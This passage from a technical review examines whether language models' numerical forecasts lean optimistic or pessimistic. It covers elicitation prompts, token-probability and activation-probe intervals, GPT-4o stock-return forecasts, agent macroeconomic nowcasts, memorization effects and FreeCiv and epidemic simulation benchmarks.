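A compromise is to ask for several candidate values in one answer, with a weight for each. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests this for probabilities and finds that the benefit is uneven. One of its prompts requires five distinct values from an eight-point scale. A model whose best estimate is 0 must list at least four higher values, and any weight it gives them raises the average. Requiring five distinct forecasts of a small count, such as deaths from a rare disease, would have the same effect. Another version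 of the prompt avoids the problem by allowing repeated values.

### Token probabilities and activations

When a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities as a second way to get intervals from GPT-4o-mini. They asked for a single whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the 20 most likely first tokens. Starting with the most likely number, they added up the probabilities until the total reached the target level, then used the lowest and highest numbers they had included as the bounds.

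| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated interval | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but the interval score got worse at 90%, where the extra width cost more than it saved in penalties. (Epstein and colleagues also corrected the stated intervals using past errors, which worked better.)

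This method builds the interval from the most likely values, so it approximates the shortest interval. It can therefore produce the same false lean if the model's distribution is skewed on the scale it answers in. An evaluator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities from the lowest number upward and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Token probabilities are harder to use for numbers with several digits. A first token of "4" could begin 4, 47 or 4,760,000, so its probability doesn't show how large the forecast is. Token probabilities may also be less reliable in current chat models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that alignment training can damage their calibration and that asking for a stated probability sometimes works better.

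In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave Llama-2-7B thousands of number series and sampled its prediction of the next value 100 times for each. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the distribution of those samples from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing the series. The probe predicts seven quantiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and is trained on each with the pinball loss.

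On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series, coverage was 88.5% when the probe's training data included other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to the probe, and 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's own answers, not the true next value. If Llama-2 tends to answer too high, a perfect probe will be too high by the same amount. Piskorz and colleagues also compared point forecasts with the truth, and the probe's errors were almost the same size as the model's. The method could help find the source of a bias. If the probe's quantiles were centred correctly but the model's written bounds were too low, the request would be the more likely cause. The method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most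 commercial models.

### A recommended prompt

For most evaluations, the best choice is probably to ask for percentiles in plain words, with no named distribution. Montréal's population serves as the example here:

> Forecast the population of the Montréal metropolitan area on 1 July 2027, as Statistics Canada will first publish it. Give five values in millions of people, so that 1 means 1,000,000 people. There should be a 1-in-20 chance that the outcome will be lower than p05, a 1-in-4 chance that it will be lower than p25, an equal chance that it will be higher or lower than p50, a 1-in-4 chance that it will be higher than p75, and a 1-in-20 chance that it will be higher than p95. Consider each value separately. The gaps between them may be equal or unequal. If you are very unsure, spread the values widely instead of declining to answer. End with one line of JSON that contains the five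 values as plain numbers.

Nobody has tested this exact wording. The example of the unit uses 1 because a realistic figure could act as an anchor. The prompt asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles because half of all outcomes should fall outside them, which provides many more misses for testing whether forecasts skew high or low. If every forecast were 30% too high, as in an earlier example, an evaluator would need about 40 questions to detect the skew from misses outside the middle 50%, compared with about 80 from misses outside the 90% interval.

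To check for anchoring, an evaluator can ask for p50 first in half of the runs and last in the other half. If the bounds differ between the two orders, the evaluator should report both sets of results.

### Checks on the answers

The five values should be in ascending order. Mandel and colleagues excluded answers whose best estimate was outside the bounds, which is reasonable, but an evaluator should also report how many answers were excluded. Sorting the values automatically is risky because it can hide a more serious mistake, such as giving the upper bound in thousands and the median in millions.

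Asking some questions twice, in different units, is a good way to find unit mistakes. The two sets of answers should differ only by the conversion factor. Renda and colleagues excluded the smaller Llama model from their main analysis because it misread units, and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others'. Their prompt also includes a warning about a mistake specific to lognormal distributions. If a model enters 30 instead of the logarithm of 30 for a typical value of $30, the resulting median is about $10 trillion.

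Repeated runs matter more for the bounds than for the median. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. The most likely choices settled quickly, but the unlikely ones kept changing. For travellers from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across 20 answers. Taking the median of each percentile over five or ten runs should reduce the noise in the bounds.

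The separate runs are worth saving because a different summary is better under the truncated-distribution account. In that account, the lower bounds from many runs are spread over a range of positions in the model's full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove, but do not test experimentally, that the 5th percentile of those lower bounds equals the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and that the 95th percentile of the upper bounds equals its 95th percentile. With β at 0.66, the median lower bound would be at about the 20th percentile, which is far too high. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles would still preserve any optimistic or pessimistic lean in the full distribution.

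Finally, the results should include refusals and unreadable answers. In the test by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low reasoning effort because it used up its token budget first. At high effort, it answered every question. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 21.5% of questions at low effort and none at high effort, yet its median error was smaller at low effort (15.9% against 20.9%), apparently because the questions it answered were easier. Skipped questions can hide a skew, as can the forecasts that Metaculus rejects. An evaluator can limit the comparison to questions that every model answered, then repeat the analysis with a simple statistical forecast in place of each missing answer.

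## Stock returns and economic forecasts

Stock returns have the most complete published evidence on where a language model puts the centre and both bounds of its forecasts. In the September 2024 version of their study, Chen and colleagues picked 100 random months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks for each month, from the smallest companies to the largest. For each of the 10,000 cases, they showed GPT-4o between five and ten years of the stock's monthly returns and asked about the next month. The prompt contained no company name or dates, so the model had little chance of recalling what happened next.

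Chen and colleagues asked for the same three numbers as in the finance executives' survey: the two ends of an 80% interval and an expected return. They compared the answers with the same statistics calculated from the returns in the prompt.

| | GPT-4o | Returns in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average lower bound (10th percentile) | −11.50% | −11.02% |
| Average expected return (mean) | 2.23% | 1.40% |
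| Average upper bound (90th percentile) | 11.89% | 14.48% |
| Outcomes below the interval | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| Outcomes inside the interval | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 12.7% | 9.3% |

The stocks then earned 1.15% on average, so GPT-4o's centre error was about +1.1 points a month. Its coverage was far better than the executives' 36%, although copying the historical percentiles would have done slightly better.

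Both of GPT-4o's bounds were below the historical percentiles, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is slightly pessimistic about extreme returns. The outcomes support this only for the upper bound. GPT-4o's lower bound was more accurate than the historical percentile, because 10.4% of outcomes fell below it and 11.6% fell below the percentile, when the correct share is 10%.

The split between 12.7% and 10.4% is weaker evidence than it would be from 10,000 independent cases, because the cases come from only 100 months and stocks tend to rise and fall together within a month. The comparison with the historical interval is more reliable because both intervals were tested on the same outcomes. More outcomes fell below the historical interval than above it, while the opposite was true of GPT-4o's interval.

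### Why the centre rose while the bounds fell

GPT-4o's central forecast can be optimistic while its upper bound is low because the model seems to have produced its three numbers in different ways. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the high central forecast to a floor at zero, since only 0.45% of the expected returns were negative. But the floor can't explain much, because at least 95% of the historical averages were already positive and the model's median forecast (2.27%) was well above the median historical average (1.29%).

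GPT-4o's average bounds, −11.50% and 11.89%, are nearly symmetric around zero. The historical percentiles are not, because individual stocks' gains in good months tend to be larger than their losses in bad ones. GPT-4o's averages look as if the model had set a roughly symmetric range around no change and chosen its expected return separately.

Chen and colleagues' regressions give some support to this reading. They estimated how each of the three answers depended on the minimum, the maximum and nine percentiles of the returns in the prompt. These are the most informative coefficients:

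| Percentile of past returns | Effect on lower bound | Effect on expected return | Effect on upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.81 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| 80th | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 90th | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

When a stock's 10th-percentile return was one point lower, GPT-4o set its lower bound 0.81 points lower and its upper bound 0.14 points higher. Raising the upper bound because bad months were worse makes sense only if returns are roughly symmetric. The upper bound also followed the 80th percentile more closely than the 90th, which would make it too low. Neighbouring percentiles tend to move together, though, so the exact split between the 80th and 90th percentile coefficients is uncertain.

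The nine percentiles had similar weights in the expected return, as they should in an average. Chen and colleagues interpret the 90th percentile's weight, the largest of the nine, as a sign of optimism. Some extra weight on both the 10th and 90th percentiles is reasonable because each represents a whole tail of the distribution. The 10th percentile's lack of the same extra weight is stronger evidence of optimism. If its weight had been 0.13, the same as the 90th's, the average forecast would have been about 0.33 points lower, which is two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the historical mean.

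### Were the forecasts "positively skewed"?

GPT-4o's intervals are longer on the lower side, although Chen and colleagues describe the forecast distributions as "positively skewed compared to historical data", which would normally mean a longer upper side. On average, the intervals reach 9.7 points above the expected return and 13.7 points below it, while the historical interval reaches 13.1 points above the mean and 12.4 below. The asymmetry index, calculated from these averages, is −0.17 for GPT-4o and +0.03 for the historical interval.

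The index is meant to use a median, but GPT-4o gave an expected value. For stocks, the median is usually lower than the mean. The actual returns in this test had a mean of 1.15% and a median of zero. If GPT-4o's median was also 1.15 points below its expected return, its index would still be negative, at −0.08. The same adjustment would raise the historical index to +0.12, so the difference between the two would be about the same as before. The interval would be symmetric only if GPT-4o's median were about 0.2%, two points below its expected return.

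### The later version of the study

The December 2025 version of the paper repeats the interval test, again using GPT-4o, on a smaller sample of 500 cases from 50 months. Of these cases, 485 produced usable forecasts. The model's expected return averaged 2.00%, compared with 1.38% in the data it was given and 1.12% realized. The intervals contained 69.3% of outcomes, with 19.3% above and 11.4% below.

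The optimistic centre and the low upper bound appear in both versions. In the later version, the upper bound averaged 10.29%, 3.8 points below the historical percentile, and the asymmetry index is −0.21. The lower bound no longer differs significantly from the historical one. Chen and colleagues now write that GPT-4o underestimates the positive skewness of stock returns, which fits the numbers better than their earlier phrase. The gap between expected and realized returns is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11), probably because the sample is much smaller.

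It isn't clear why coverage fell by more than seven points. Intervals based on the historical percentiles did almost as well as before, at 78.0%, so harder cases can't be the main reason. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name GPT-4o. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 plays finance chiefs, warns that a vendor can replace the version behind a model's name without notice. Anyone who repeats a test for optimism or pessimism should record the dates of the runs and, where possible, include a model with downloadable weights.

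Changing the instructions made little difference. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, to choose a suitable statistical model, to avoid human biases, or to picture the whole distribution before answering. The expected return remained 0.56 to 0.87 points above the historical mean, and the upper bound remained at least 3.2 points too low compared with historical returns. Asking for probabilities in bins, which reduces optimism in people, didn't remove GPT-4o's optimism either.

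Changing the format of the data affected GPT-4o's forecasts much more than asking for a future price instead of a return, which had little effect. When the model was given past returns as a bar chart, its forecasts were above the historical mean, as they were with plain numbers. When it was given the same history as a line chart of prices, they were below the mean. The difference was 1.76 points a month. An evaluator who had tested only price charts might have concluded that the model was pessimistic.

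The forecast horizon may matter too. GPT-4o's mean forecast for the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year. The historical average is 1.38% a month, or 18% a year compounded.

### Other models and recent trends

No published study seems to have repeated the test of both bounds on a model from 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues tried other models on a simpler question, whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall over six months, but the results do not show where those models would put a 90th percentile. The answers of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.74, and all of the models expected recent trends to continue.

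GPT-4o's answers to this question were bullish, averaging 0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.06 in a survey of individual investors. But the index gained 0.73% a month over the period, so bullish answers were often right.

The best-replicated finding is that models extrapolate from recent returns, which can change whether their forecasts skew optimistic or pessimistic. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) asked a language model for monthly forecasts of stocks in the S&P 500. When a stock's latest return was 10 points higher, the forecast was about 3.9 points higher, but in Chen and colleagues' weekly data, actual returns tended to reverse. A model that extrapolates will forecast too high after a good run and too low after a bad one, so a test that follows a rising market will make it look optimistic. Evaluators can safely report results separately for rising and falling series,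 because the recent trend is known when the forecast is made.

### Growth, inflation and unemployment

There is less evidence on direction for the wider economy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested nowcasts, which are estimates of an indicator for the current or just-finished period made before the official figure comes out. Four AI agents with web search made hourly nowcasts of sixteen US indicators whose official figures were released between December 2025 and early May 2026. The agents gave single numbers without intervals, so the results can show centre error but not asymmetry or miss balance.

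The study's main score measures accuracy by converting each nowcast's distance from the economists' consensus into a predicted stock market move and comparing that with the actual move. GPT-5 tied with the consensus, and the other three agents scored lower. A second score, called "directional", measures whether the predicted market move had the right sign, not whether the nowcasts ran high or low.

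The appendices are more useful for measuring a lean because they give the sign of some individual errors.

| Indicator | Agent | Nowcast | Official figure | Tilt of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, fourth quarter of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.24% | 1.4% | Good news |
| Inflation, February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5% for most of the period | 2.4% | Bad news |
| Inflation, March 2026 | Qwen3-80B | 2.6% to 2.7% | 3.3% | Good news |
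| Unemployment, two months | Qwen3-235B | 3.9% | 4.3% to 4.4% | Good news |
| Housing starts, January 2026 | GPT-5 | 1.26 million | 1.49 million | Bad news |

Zhao and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate each agent's weaknesses, so averaging them would mean little. The economists' consensus for GDP growth was also too high, at 2.8%. Still, the table is a reason not to label any model simply optimistic or pessimistic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far too optimistic about growth and slightly too pessimistic about inflation. Its inflation error was also a single repeated mistake, because it gave the same 2.5% forecast for 143 hours in a row.

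All four agents made errors in the same direction when a series changed course sharply.

| Monthly change | Official figure | Economists' consensus | Range of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February 2026 | −1.4% | −1.2% | −0.50% to +0.89% |
| Industrial production, March 2026 | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.15% to +0.30% |
| Retail sales, March 2026 | +1.7% | +1.4% | +0.40% to +0.60% |

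The agents' forecasts were too high for the two declines and too low for the surge. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smoothing toward the recent trend, which would not be optimism. Part of the pattern also comes from choosing releases with surprising outcomes, and the economists' consensus missed in the same direction on all three. Comparing the agents with the consensus gives better evidence. Every agent's error was more than three times as large as the consensus error on durable goods and retail sales, but the errors were similar on industrial production.

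In a later test, from July to August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from the consensus in the right direction on only 38% of releases, and its departures were too large on average. A team of agents built on the same model made much smaller departures and got the direction right 54% of the time. These figures measure errors relative to other forecasters, so they don't show whether the forecasts were skewed upward or downward.

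Zhao and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the average signed error for each indicator. The agents made hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but sixteen indicators over five months give at most 80 outcomes to check them against, and no more than five for any one indicator. A single energy shock in March affected several of these outcomes.

Work from central banks has mostly addressed accuracy. In the St. Louis Fed's review, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that language models could forecast US inflation about as accurately as professional forecasters, but the test used past data. In the San Francisco Fed working paper *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time. These were largely inaccurate and stale, although forecasts from simulated past dates were comparable to standard benchmarks. An outdated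 forecast is too low while inflation is rising and too high while it is falling, so staleness does not skew forecasts in a fixed direction.

### How known outcomes can hide a lean

The contrast that Alam and colleagues found would be expected if the model could recall some of the simulated test's answers from its training data. This problem is especially likely with economic data, because newspapers, agencies and textbooks repeat the same headline figures for years. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, studies how much of this information language models can recall.

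Suppose a backtest uses 100 past inflation figures and the model has memorized 75 of them exactly. On the other 25, its forecasts are 0.4 points too low on average, and its 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time. Across the whole test, the average error is −0.1 points. Coverage is 90%, because the 75 memorized figures fall inside their intervals, as do 15 of the other 25. A model with a clear downward lean and serious overconfidence would seem nearly unbiased and perfectly calibrated. Detecting the lean would take about four times as many questions as a test on unknown outcomes, because the memorized figures provide no evidence of it.

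Search can have the same effect as memory. Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 keep estimating inflation, unemployment and GDP for five days after the official releases. Its estimates for all three moved to the published figures within the first day. If a test accidentally included those days, most of the earlier error would disappear from the average.

This makes a bias that appears in a backtest more credible than the absence of one. Chen and colleagues point out that memorization would usually make a bias harder to find, because it brings forecasts closer to the truth. They also ran their ranking test on weeks after GPT-4o's training data ended, and the model extrapolated about as strongly as it had in earlier weeks. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* adds that a model with knowledge of future returns should make profitable forecasts instead of extrapolating from past returns.

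Partial knowledge is an exception because it can skew forecasts in one direction. A model that recalls the 2008 financial crisis but not its exact timing might forecast a recession for 2006 and appear pessimistic. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) has models forecast the 2021 rise in US inflation from the viewpoint of older and younger economists, and a vague memory of what followed could push both sets of forecasts up. Data revisions can also make a model appear biased. If an agency first reports 100,000 new jobs and later raises the figure to 150,000, a model that recalls the revised figure will seem too optimistic when the evaluator compares it with the first release. The question should therefore specify which release counts.

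The fake-date tests by Eliseev and Seleznev could help measure these effects. If a model's average inflation forecast is 3.0% with the real date and 2.4% with a fake future date, the real date has raised the forecast by 0.6 percentage points. The shift could come from knowledge of the outcome or of the period in general, but either way the original forecast is poor evidence of any skew in the model's forecasts of the real future.

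*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes another approach, estimating how likely it is that Llama-3.3-70B learned each outcome in training. The study regresses the next day's stock return on the model's prediction from company news, the estimated chance that it had learned the outcome, and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means that predictions are more strongly related to returns when the model is more likely to have learned the outcome, which suggests leakage.

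An evaluator could adapt this method to measure a lean by using the signed error as the quantity to explain:

forecast − outcome = a + b × (chance that the model knows the outcome)

The coefficient a estimates the average error on outcomes the model hasn't memorized. In the inflation example, a would be −0.4 and b would be +0.4, so the regression would reveal the lean hidden in the overall average. This works only if the memorized outcomes are otherwise similar to the rest. If famous surprises are the most likely to be memorized, the two groups may differ in exactly the cases where a lean would be largest.

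## Growing series: epidemics, prices and simulated worlds

Simulated worlds avoid the problem of known outcomes, because no model can have memorized the result of a game that hasn't been played. Two papers from the Forecasting Research Institute used simulated worlds and seem to disagree. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported that more capable models set their upper bounds so high on fast-growing series that their scores got worse. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) found that upper quantiles were far too low and that more capable models scored better.

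Counting misses above and below the intervals separately resolves most of the disagreement. The two papers still disagree about how capability relates to scores in the game they both use.

### A game with no known ending

The game is FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and write a report on each civilization's treasury, territory, population and other measures, including the history of each measure. A model reads the report and forecasts, for example, the size of one civilization's treasury at turn 210. The researchers then let the game continue and look up the answer.

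In the May paper, models forecast six quantities 30 to 210 turns ahead, giving 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each. Each question had one outcome. Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by their CRPS and compared the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that it always forecast worse.

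The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210. The long-range correlation was still negative, at −0.68, when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, so it isn't due to one company's models.

Pinball losses show that the 90th percentile forecasts were responsible. On the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation between model capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation at the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. More capable models had raised their 90th percentiles to follow earlier growth, which led to large pinball losses when the growth ended.

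Treasuries account for much of this. In 91% of the games, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.26, which could be chance (p = 0.18). The two quantities that rarely or never fall, technologies and overall score, had slightly positive correlations.

### Fast growth that breaks

A strategy game is too complicated to show whether the growth or the crash causes the trouble, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 artificial epidemics with the standard SIR model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. The language models saw 60 days of new infections as plain numbers, with no hint of what the numbers counted, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. An intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70% at some point after those 60 days. The correlation with capability was −0.62.

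In a control series that grew by a steady amount and then dropped in the same way, the correlation was +0.61. It was also positive when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't put capable models at a disadvantage.

Much of the difference comes from how quickly exponential and linear trends grow. A count that grows by 10% a day is about 490 million times larger after 210 days, while one that gains 10% of its starting value each day is only 22 times larger. If both series then collapse, a forecaster who correctly extended the exponential trend makes a far larger error than one who extended the linear trend. A weaker model that fails to detect exponential growth avoids that larger error by accident.

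Merrill and colleagues didn't test series whose fast growth continues, where high upper bounds should be an advantage. A 90th percentile should be high enough to cover continued growth if the chance of it continuing is above 10%, and nobody can work out that chance from 60 unlabelled numbers. The experiment shows that capable models' upper bounds perform poorly when growth doesn't continue, but it can't show that they are too high for growing series in general.

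The pattern also appeared in real data, again with plain numbers:

| Series | Correlation with ECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
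| Measles, US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| Influenza, recent US seasons | +0.14 | not reported (p = 0.50) |
| Influenza, 1919–1951 epidemics | +0.22 | not reported (p = 0.64) |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than their intervals suggest. Merrill and colleagues chose these series because the growth had already ended, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating how often models fail this way. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to continued growth might have been reasonable and would still have scored badly on all three. The 19 housing markets also fell in the same national crash, so they are closer to one event than to 19.

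The measles data are better in this respect. They include 1,339 series, covering every state and season from 1928 to 1962 with enough reported cases. Influenza is the exception, which Merrill and colleagues expected because its epidemics grow less explosively. The recent seasons are a reasonable test of that explanation because 27 models forecast them. The older epidemics add little, since only seven models forecast them.

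### Model size and post-training

More capable models are usually also newer and trained differently. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared Llama-3.1, Meta's open model, at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested each size before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. All four models continued the same 100 artificial epidemics and 100 steadily growing series.

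This table gives the CRPS at 210 days, where lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme results at both ends.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Steady growth, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, before | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

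Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse. No artificial epidemic had a population above one million, so the last trimmed mean implies forecasts of billions of infections per person. The models were not given the population. At 70B, post-training hardly changed the median but increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics. At 405B, it increased the error at least tenfold on 63% of them and also raised the median.

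These models continued a row of numbers rather than stating percentiles, so the result doesn't establish that post-training raises the 90th percentile a model would state when asked. It also can't show which step of post-training is responsible, because Meta released only the finished versions.

### Warning the model or naming the series

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model that growth can stop. Merrill and colleagues added a sentence saying that "the current trend may or may not continue". The correlation changed substantially only for house prices, from −0.67 to −0.26. It went from −0.59 to −0.50 for hyperinflation and from −0.54 to −0.60 for COVID-19.

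Naming the series had more effect, but not for every series. When the prompt gave the country and start date, the correlation for COVID-19 went from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices improved by a similar amount. It improved less for measles and the artificial epidemics, and not at all for hyperinflation.

Memory may partly explain the COVID-19 result, because the prompt identified the outbreak. Memory is less likely to have affected a second measles test, because its prompt described the numbers only as the course of a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. At 20 weeks the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08, and at 16 weeks from −0.45 to −0.27. Because a correlation only compares models with one another, these figures don't show whether the capable models improved or the weaker ones got worse.

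Hyperinflation is the hardest case to explain, because the models had the relevant knowledge. When asked directly what had happened in each country, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast for late-1980s Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

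### Why yes-or-no questions reverse the ranking

In the same simulated games, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. Performance was measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no).

The reversal came from the scoring method, not the questions. Merrill and colleagues took the models' percentiles for the four quantities that often fall and calculated the probability each forecast gave to an above-median outcome. Scored on these probabilities, the forecasts had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, compared with −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS.

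For example, suppose the outcome is 1,000 cases, and two forecasters each give a 90% chance to that number. The first puts the other 10% on 3,000 cases and the second puts it on one million. Both therefore give a 10% chance of more than 2,000 cases and get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. The CRPS adds up this loss over every possible threshold, so the first forecaster's is 20 and the second's is 9,990. A forecaster who was certain of zero cases would have scored 1,000.

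On the measles data, Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. The errors that worsen their CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds above nearly all the outcomes, where an ordinary yes-or-no benchmark would hardly ever include a question.

### A thousand replays of each game

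With only one outcome per question, a surprising result could be due to chance. To address this, Lee and colleagues copied eight FreeCiv games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random numbers, which gave a distribution of outcomes to compare with each forecast. Twenty-four models answered 300 numerical questions about outcomes 30 to 150 turns ahead, giving 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each.

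At 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the predicted 75th percentile, when 25% should have. This share was above 55% at every horizon and peaked at 69.1% at 60 turns, so the upper quantiles were too low even for fairly near dates. It was above 25% for eight of the nine kinds of question. The exception was the number of great wonders (special buildings) that civilizations would complete, where the share was 8.2%.

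The models' 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of the replayed outcomes. More capable models scored better, with a correlation that was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon.

The models' unfamiliarity with the game may explain part of the downward lean. Most quantities grew strongly after turn 60, and hardly any city had changed hands by then, so the reports contained little evidence of the later changes. A simple rule that added the average change in other games to the current value had an error score of 0.070, while the best model, which did not have the results of those games, had a score of 0.402.

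The yes-or-no questions fit this explanation. On questions about whether an event would happen or a quantity would pass some level, the models' probabilities were 21 to 26 percentage points too low on average. On questions about which of two civilizations would be ahead, where growth common to both cancels out, there was no average error. But some of the shortfall comes from selection, because Lee and colleagues chose these questions so that their true probabilities were evenly spread. For events they chose for their rarity, the models' probabilities were too high, at 13% to 34% against a true average of 2%.

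Forecasts for treasuries skew the other way. In June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described an earlier version of the benchmark with one outcome per question. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of all treasuries ended below the models' 10th percentiles, when only a tenth should have. The models read the reports almost perfectly when asked about the present, so misreading can't explain this. Their lower bounds were too high because they gave too little weight to a collapse.

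The November set has no treasury questions. Lee and colleagues first hypothesized that lower quartiles would be too high, but the combined results didn't support this. They later found the upper-quartile error in wider checks and describe the analysis as exploratory.

None of this amounts to general optimism or pessimism, since low upper bounds are pessimistic about a civilization's population but optimistic about measles.

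### One set of measles forecasts, two conclusions

Lee and colleagues tested whether the error also occurs outside simulations, using the same 1,339 measles series as Merrill and colleagues. At 20 weeks, an average of 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile across 28 models, and the share was too high for every model. When they discuss measles, they don't mention the earlier finding that capable models' upper bounds hurt their forecasts.

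The May paper contains very similar numbers in an appendix:

| Forecasts in the May paper | Outcomes above the median | Outcomes above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 50% | 10% |
| Simulated game, 210 turns ahead (four quantities that often fall) | 56% | 39% |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | 90% | 79% |

In both papers, the models' upper quantiles were too low on average. More capable models tended to come closer to having 90% of outcomes fall below their 90th percentile. The correlation between ECI and the share of outcomes below that percentile was +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles.

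A forecaster's 90th percentiles can be exceeded at the correct rate and still have a worse pinball loss than percentiles that are exceeded too often, because a single very high forecast can add a large loss. Suppose five measles seasons end with 500 cases a week and five end with 100. One forecaster always gives a 90th percentile of 300. Half of the outcomes exceed it, and the average pinball loss is 100. Another forecaster gives 400 for one of the large seasons, 20,000 for one of the small ones and 600 for the other eight. Only one outcome in ten exceeds these forecasts, as it should, but the average loss is 232. Without the forecast of 20,000, it would be 37.

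Something like this probably happened with measles. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while at 16 weeks the best models averaged around 400. When a forecast is too low, its CRPS can't exceed the outcome itself, and state outbreaks were far smaller than 100,000 cases, so these averages must come from enormous overestimates. Less capable models made them too. DeepSeek-V3, whose ECI of 137 is well below the group's highest of 155, was one of the models with an average above 100,000 at 16 weeks.

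Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to routine seasons, in which a high 90th percentile is far above an ordinary outcome. Their counts only partly support this explanation. At 16 weeks, 79% of measles outcomes were above the 90th percentile, so all overestimates at that percentile came from the remaining 21%. The poor scores seem better explained by a minority of very large errors than by a general tendency to overestimate. Repeating the ranking with medians, or on a log scale, would test this. Merrill and colleagues report medians for the Llama comparison but not for the main group of models.

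The measles series also favour outcomes above the forecasts. Each history starts at the late-summer low point and stops while cases are rising. The researchers used data from the whole season to place that stopping point before the peak, but the model receives only twelve plain numbers, which don't show that a peak is coming. Merrill and colleagues correctly emphasize that they didn't select seasons by severity, but Lee and colleagues are right to call this a selected retrospective task. The exceedance rates reflect both a lean in the forecasts and the choice of where the forecasts start.

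In a smaller set of matched forecasts, labelling the data to tell the models what the numbers represented raised the share of outcomes above the models' 75th percentile from 85.5% to 91.8%. In the May paper, a label made the capable models look better relative to the others. Both effects would follow if labels lowered the forecasts, producing fewer absurd overestimates and more ordinary underestimates. This is a guess, since neither paper reports how far the label moved the percentiles.

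### Why the game gave opposite correlations

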